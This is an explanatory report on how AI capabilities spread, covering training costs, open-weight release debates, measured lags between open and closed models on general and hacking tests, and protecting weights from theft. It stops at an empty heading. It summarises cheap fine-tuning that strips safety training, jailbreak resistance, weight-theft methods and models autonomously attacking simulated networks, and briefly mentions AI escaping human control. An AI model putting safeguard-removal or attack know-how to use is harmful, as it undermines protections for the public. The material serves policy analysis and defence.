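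*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of the falling cost. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, which produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Cheaper hardware improves *f*ₕ and better training methods improve *f*ₐ, so the same money buys more performance over time.

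For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Greater efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires less money, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders also advance. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and training costs keep falling tenfold every two years, as in the GPT-3 example.

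| Year | Cost of training a model with the capability | What a new $100 million model would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 4 | $1 million | $10 billion |
| 6 | $100,000 | $100 billion |

The second column shows the access effect. A company with $10 million reaches the capability in year 2, and a small group with $100,000 reaches it in year 6. The third column shows the performance effect. By the time the small group catches up in year 6, a company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $100 billion in year 0.

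In this example, a smaller spender lags by two years for each factor of ten between the budgets:

lag = 2 × log₁₀(larger budget ÷ smaller budget)

If costs fall tenfold every two years, a group with $100,000 can afford a capability six years after a company with $100 million, because the company's budget is a thousand times larger (2 × 3 = 6). If costs fell tenfold every year, the lag would be three years. The lag for new capabilities gets longer when the largest budgets grow. Pilz and colleagues report that large investors have been able to double their spending on training every two years. A company spending $200 million in year 2 could reach a new capability about 6.6 years before a group that still had $100,000.

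These lags apply only to people who train their own models. If the company publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, others can skip the training cost. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise developers to be cautious about publishing advanced models and to give the weights only to responsible researchers. They also note that the biggest spenders may not be the first to develop a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

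Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching mines and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that AI often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a related argument about the effort nonproliferation requires. For nuclear weapons, it took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was partly enforceable because the weapons depend on a physical material.

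Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their security, use the best available models to work on defensive software, stockpile protective equipment, or expand disease outbreak monitoring. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

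Society can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, through better tests and forecasts, or by ending it later, through delays in open release. Toner supports both, and she values the current practice in which companies keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also thinks export controls on chips could work for frontier targets, such as limiting how many companies or countries can build the largest clusters, but are useless for stopping someone from assembling eight chips in a basement.

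What to do with the time is the subject of Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, others gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Controls on models act at the first two steps. Adaptation acts at the last three, and the authors have a name for the measures at each:

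- *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. A company can hide its employees' contact details from criminals who want to send them deceptive emails, and the state can punish those who do.
- *Defence* prevents the use from succeeding. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and limit how many people can open sensitive files.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after an attack succeeds. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, and a hospital can keep backup power in case hackers disable the grid.

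The distinction resembles the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls. They expect controls to weaken as training gets cheaper, and cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024.

Adaptation works regardless of the pathway by which a capability spreads. Better security against theft does not prevent distillation, but a DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop an attacker whether the attacker's model was stolen, distilled or downloaded. Adaptation also leaves useful abilities in place, such as the knowledge of viruses that students and medical researchers need.

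The performance effect may help defenders too. The company with the strongest model can find software flaws and help to fix them before people with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues identify two situations in which this advantage could fail. The first is when performance nears a ceiling, which lets latecomers catch up. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model now adds almost nothing. A leader near such a ceiling could still run many more copies of its model. The second is when a field favours attackers. Even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker model. In such cases, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the capability itself.

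Preparation can also be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that countries took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. If AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, she doubts society would adapt in time. She limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

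### Release openly

Supporters of open release object to counting every harmful use of an open model as harm caused by openness. Many criminals would have managed with a search engine, older software or a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do. They propose six steps for assessing it:

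1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The marginal risk from an open model depends partly on defences. Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 fraudulent emails a year and its filters stop 95% of them, so 50 get through. An open model then lets the criminals send 3,000. If the filters work equally well on the new emails, 150 get through, and the marginal risk is 100 emails a year. If the company responds by improving its filters to 98%, 60 get through, and the marginal risk falls to 10.

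Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of possible misuse and found that six left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They conclude that none of the six was enough on its own to demonstrate an added risk, not that the studies were wrong. They also applied the steps to two threats.

In the first case, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long had other tools for finding flaws, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. Defenders could also search their own systems the same way and repair what they found. This judgement, from February 2024, assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that improved models don't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

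The authors reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, judging that the added risk was considerable and the defences were weak. Open models made such images much easier to produce, and people could run the models on a laptop or phone. Even so, they thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of general-purpose image models that were already public. They favoured action against versions tailored to produce such images and against the distribution of the images.

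The argument depends on the benefits of openness as well as on marginal risk. Researchers need model weights for several kinds of work on how models function and how to make them safe. Companies regularly retire closed models, which can make experiments on them impossible to repeat. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone. Open models also let more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this alone.

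Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models may reduce shared weaknesses, because people can customise them more freely and so may end up using a more varied set of models. When many services depend on the same product, one flaw can affect them all, as with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws disclosed in widely used processors in 2018. But releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee every benefit of openness. Researchers who want to trace a model's biases also need its training data, which many developers of open models keep private.

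In July 2026 a large part of the industry defended open release. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was considering restrictions. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the company's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

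In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) quotes the signatories' reply to the claim that closed models are safer. They replied that outsiders can break into or misuse closed models, which can also fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. They also defended distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and wanted the law to address unlawful copying case by case rather than broadly restrict the technique.

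The signatories had commercial interests in the outcome. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had little to lose from free competitors. That explanation fits OpenAI less well, because it sells such access and later joined a list that Willison put at 235 companies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Anthropic had a commercial interest too. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open models would shield his company from competition, though he said that had never been his goal.

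Some supporters care most about who holds power over AI. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, appeared after the American government and Anthropic had each restricted what others could do with frontier models. According to the letter, the two decisions showed that a government or a single company could control other people's access. A business or country that already has a copy of the weights doesn't need permission from either.

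*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) considers the countries that depend most on open-weight models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips. China and the United States together had nearly as many of these locations as the rest of the world combined. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. If rich countries restrict open weights, Gomes expects poorer ones to rely more on foreign cloud companies.

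Gomes also expects restrictions to make some risks harder to see. People who lose lawful access may turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody checks what they do. He compares model weights to encryption software, which is also easy to copy and which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s.

But Gomes supports release only with conditions. He wants chips to create signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and report regularly to an oversight body. To prevent abuse, no government or company could shut chips down alone. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he would control AI through chips because they are physical, but he hopes this would let weights circulate more freely. He concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

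Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't account for kinds of harm nobody has thought of, and that it offers no way to weigh the added risk of a release against the benefits. Two people could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether to release a model, because one worries more about concentrated power and the other about a rare catastrophe.

### Where the views part

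Many of the remaining disagreements concern facts that evidence could help to settle.

Companies and governments have time to build defences if a capability takes years to spread, but if it takes a few months, a power company may not be able to replace vulnerable equipment before attackers get the capability. Rapid spread also weakens the case for keeping a model closed, because secrecy then gives defenders little extra time while denying people the model's benefits. Supporters of control can reply that a few months are still valuable if defenders only need to install a software update. Whether the delay is long enough therefore depends on how long a particular defence takes.

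**Control over each pathway.** A developer can decide not to publish its own weights, but it can't stop a rival from publishing. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on chip controls to slow others down, while Toner expects these to fail once a capability runs on ordinary hardware. Anthropic believes that governments should stop distillation at industrial scale, while the signatories of the July letter fear rules that would also restrict ordinary research. That dispute depends partly on whether a company can distinguish someone copying its model from a customer with many questions.

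**The durability of safeguards.** Hendrycks and colleagues report that some closed systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with a model's weights can remove many safeguards cheaply. Both observations favour keeping capable models closed. Gomes answers that closed models are vulnerable too if customers can fine-tune them. He cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a closed OpenAI model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. If developers could build safeguards that survived fine-tuning, they could publish more models safely, and supporters of control would have less reason to object.

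An attacker who obtains a capable model may still lack materials, skill or money, and defenders may have the same model. Supporters of open release expect these obstacles to prevent much of the harm, and supporters of preparation want to add more. Amodei doubts they would be enough in biology, where an attack might need only common materials and a vaccine could take years. Software companies, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Someone could therefore support a ban on publishing a model with an expert virologist's skills and still want developers to publish one that is good at finding software flaws.

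## How fast have past AI capabilities spread?

Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed ones in about two to seven months, depending on the test and how the lag is measured. In the early 2020s, catching up took almost two years.

### GPT-3 and its first open equal

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities describe what other developers did next. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later. An equally good open model, OPT-175B, took 23 months. Meta built it as a copy of GPT-3 and released it in May 2022.

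Even that release was only partly open, because Meta approved each request for the weights. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get them. Soon afterwards, the research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. But in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3. The closest was a model from Tsinghua University and a Chinese start-up, Zhipu AI. That company now trades abroad as Z.ai, and its models performed best among open models in the 2026 hacking tests described below.

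The main barrier was computing power. Cottier's estimates show how quickly it fell:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates are rough, with a 90% interval for GPT-3's total cost of $15 million to $130 million. Meta had newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, and by 2022 other developers had published tools and advice for training large models. Expertise was the next biggest barrier, since a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of this size. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

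DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain DeepMind's seven months. According to Cottier, they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve with size, until OpenAI published its results. Cottier thinks another developer would have needed about six more months to make the discovery without those papers (90% interval: 1 to 18 months), so OpenAI sped up its rivals by publishing, even without giving them any weights.

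By the time Meta released OPT-175B, other groups had built nine similar models, mostly through small changes to known methods. None of these groups made their weights widely available. The capability had spread among well-funded companies long before the public got it, and when the public got it depended on when one of those companies chose to release its weights.

### The average lag on general tests

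Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures the lag across many models, which gives a larger sample than a single famous model. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023.

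In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the best available models by an average of four months so far that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score, found the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. It then averaged the results.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Index scores are uncertain, so the researchers repeatedly drew new random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every score. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

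Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the difference between the two standards. It was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had been available since 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was still behind a model released five months earlier. The generous standard would count the two as level if Kimi K2.6 scored higher in just one recalculation in twenty.

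A simpler method gives similar results. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open release, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat the open model's score to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
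|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model by this measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

Raschka's lags show no steady trend, and Epoch's average rose slightly between its two reports. Most of the large drop in the lag since GPT-3 had therefore happened by about 2023 or 2024, and general tests show little sign that the lag is still shrinking.

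### The lag in hacking skill

For dangerous capabilities, the lag in the particular skill matters more than the overall average. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its first public measurement of the lag in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

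AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which required a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out how software functions without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. The tasks came in four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
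| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. This was true at all four levels, although the expert level had only eight tasks, which is few for a comparison. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

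The second kind of test was a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without human help. AISI reports results for one, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps in order, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

The open models lagged further here. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

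AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't manage one particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, so they don't show how any of the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

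The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

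The prices for the range overstate the saving, because DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far for its $1.19. The narrow tasks allow a fairer comparison, since both models in each pair succeeded every time. On these tasks, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2.

Lower prices could make up for some of the lag by letting users buy more tokens. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks, which rates models by how long a task they can handle, measured in the time a person would need. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. The best models' task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this 3.4-fold gain equals about ten months of progress. Lyptus also found that open models trail the best closed models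 by about 5.7 months, which means they can handle tasks about half as long.

An attacker with an open model might therefore catch up by paying for longer runs. But open models may not gain as much from a bigger budget as GPT-5.3-Codex did. GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's range with a limit of 100 million tokens.

Two other measurements of hacking skill fall within AISI's range. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported results from a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. The best open model at that time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

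AISI describes the lag as preparation time. During these months, defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without the same safeguards. Preparation time starts later than Toner's adaptation buffer because it begins when a closed model has the capability, not when someone forecasts it. Only defenders with access to that model get the full benefit.

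### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 at release, all tests | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 at release, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at release, hacking | 4–7 months |
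| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

**The measured lag depends on the date of measurement.** Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 and 93 days, are for the same score. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had first reached that score. By 3 December there was still no better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day and drops when someone releases a better open model. Epoch's daily average includes these waiting periods, while AISI measured the lag only at release.

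This may explain much of the difference between AISI's result and the October figure for GLM-5.3. In Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare today's best open model with the closed models of "6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was released by 21 August. If Epoch did count back from October, nearly two of the six to seven months had passed since the model's release, and the lag at release was between four and five months.

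How far open models trail depends on the skill tested. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but like a model from February 2026 in hacking. Open models can also do worse in a single skill than in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open models trailed by about seven months. A general average can therefore overstate or understate the lag for a particular dangerous capability. None of these measurements covers assistance with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking result to other abilities.

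**Training towards the test.** Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and may train their models on them, deliberately or not. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and gives this as a plausible reason why its figures understate the lag.

CAISI's coding results fit that explanation. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard benchmarks. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. On a public coding benchmark, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 was smaller, 75% against 87%. The two tests require somewhat different skills, so practice may not explain all of the change in the gap.

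Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, scored 99.5%. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. An index that heavily weights nearly solved benchmarks will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

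**Unreleased models.** Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and gives the same caution. In the GPT-3 case, according to Cottier, DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but delayed its paper by about nine months, partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. An outsider who counted from the paper would have dated the capability too late and calculated too short a lag.

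Whether to count unreleased models depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how long only a few actors have a capability should count from the first unreleased model that has it. A bank that wants to test its own systems should count from the date it gets access, because it can't start testing before then.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Articles about the lag between open and closed models sometimes treat the two lags as the same, but they differ because some leading open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, were American, and some Chinese models are closed.

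### From open weights to a home computer

An individual who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it at home. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. Even compressed to about half a byte each, they would fill nearly 600 gigabytes, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. The second stage of spread lasts until a smaller model has the same ability.

Epoch AI measured this wait in August 2025. It found that a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run a model about as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. That wait is shorter than Toner's estimate of a couple of years.

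The researchers first worked out how large a model the card could hold. A model needs memory for its weights, for the text it is working on, and for supporting software:

memory = weights + working text + software

The card's 32 gigabytes come to 29.8 in the binary units that computers use. The researchers set aside 6.6 of those units for the working text and 2 for software, which left about 21 for the weights. At 0.54 bytes per weight, that is enough for a model with roughly 40 billion weights. They then compared the best models below that size with the best models of any size by drawing a trend line for each group and measuring the average distance between the lines.

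| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (a mix of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes on which answer is better) | 12.4 months |

These figures measure the lag behind the frontier, so they include the time before any open model caught up. That first stage averaged three months over roughly the same period, according to Epoch. The step from a large open model to one that fits on a gaming graphics card therefore took between three and nine months.

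Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The lag based on users' votes is the longest in the table, which is consistent with this. But on that measure, small models were also improving faster than frontier models, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

The size limit depends on how much text the model has to keep in memory. Models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens at a time, which makes the working text take up about 15 units instead of 6.6. By the same arithmetic, the card could then hold only about 25 billion weights. This matters for hacking, where AISI's tests allowed millions of tokens per attempt. None of Epoch's four measures tests hacking, and its list of findings up to October 2026 has no newer estimate for home hardware.

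Most people who want to use a large open model can rent a computer instead of waiting for a smaller model. GLM-5.2's attempts at the 32-step attack cost about $46 each at Z.ai's prices. Home hardware matters most to someone who wants to run a model where no company can see what they are doing or cut them off.

### Causes of the lag, and the next jump

A lag measures the time between two scores, and different combinations of pathways could produce the same lag. In the worked example in the section on pathways, theft, distillation and independent development together gave a mean wait of five months. Independent development alone would give the same mean if it took rivals five months on average. Closing the distillation route would double the wait in the first case but have no effect in the second, and a government that knows only the lag can't tell which case it is in.

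Cottier could identify the routes by which GPT-3's capabilities spread because developers had described their methods in papers. The case studies left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part. Cottier expected, with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would publish less, which would make such routes harder to identify. For recent models, some observers suspect that distillation shortens the lag, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

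The lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights. On 3 December 2026, Amazon Ergo was the best American open model by Raschka's measure, and it was 177 days behind the frontier. If Chinese companies had kept their weights private, the lag that day would probably have been about six months instead of three, even if every developer had been just as capable.

Past averages may also be a poor guide to how fast a sudden advance will spread. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed developer makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. They identify three periods: the early growth in model size, models that reason before answering, and models that carry out long tasks on their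 own. In each new period, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the previous one.

Three periods allow only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models is subjective. But if the gap does grow and shrink in cycles, an average over several years mixes the long gaps after a breakthrough with the short gaps late in a cycle. A dangerous capability that first appears with a breakthrough could therefore take longer than average to spread.

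The closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI similarly cautioned that its 4-to-7-month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Had the lag held, an open model would have caught up with the April models between August and November.

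GLM-5.3 was available by late August. Writing for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had first done about five months earlier. So the lag roughly held, at least for that ability. One case is weak evidence about how fast the next jump will spread, and the frontier has since advanced. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, while the best open model scored 337.

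## Can model weights be protected from theft and leaks?

Developers can probably protect model weights from most criminals, but not yet from a capable state that makes stealing them a priority. A thief can use the developer's model as soon as the weights are copied, without waiting several months for an open-weight model to catch up.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, gives rough figures for how much a thief saves by stealing a model instead of training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running such a model, the only part a thief has to pay for, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its calculations are arranged), but may be able to infer it from the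 weights.

The developer's filters and account bans stay behind, and fine-tuning can remove trained refusals.

RAND focuses on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the other ingredients of a model. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees can do their work without being able to copy them.

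A thief may keep a stolen model private. A state, in particular, has good reason to do so, since publishing the model would alert the developer and give it to the state's rivals. But the model can still leak to the public years later if the thief has poor security.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. RAND sorts them into nine categories:

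- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including imitation of a model through its outputs
- eavesdropping and other indirect access to data or networks
- physical entry, from a burglary to a military takeover
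- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from 1 to 5. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class of attacker. It placed each defence in the lowest level where attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks.

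| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
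| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outbound data; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company can fix every flaw in its software and still lose the weights through a bribed engineer. RAND found eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

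The experts largely agreed on the two lowest security levels (SLs) and disagreed most about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where developers stand in 2026

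Anthropic has published the most specific account of its position. It designed its main security standard, ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard originally excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider under a state's influence.

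*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's own report, reports that Anthropic still did not claim it could stop state attackers who use previously unknown methods. Anthropic also wrote that no other frontier developer could stop them. It aims for roughly SL3 on RAND's security scale against outsiders, but a lower level against insiders.

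The same document lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access, and a rule that only approved programs can run. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how complete the protection is.

Anthropic has also changed its commitments. Its earlier safety policy set out the security measures it would require at each level of capability, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, is instead built around a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic cited RAND's conclusion about SL5 to explain why one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.

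There is less evidence about other developers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up about the know-how behind models, says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

### Known leaks and break-ins

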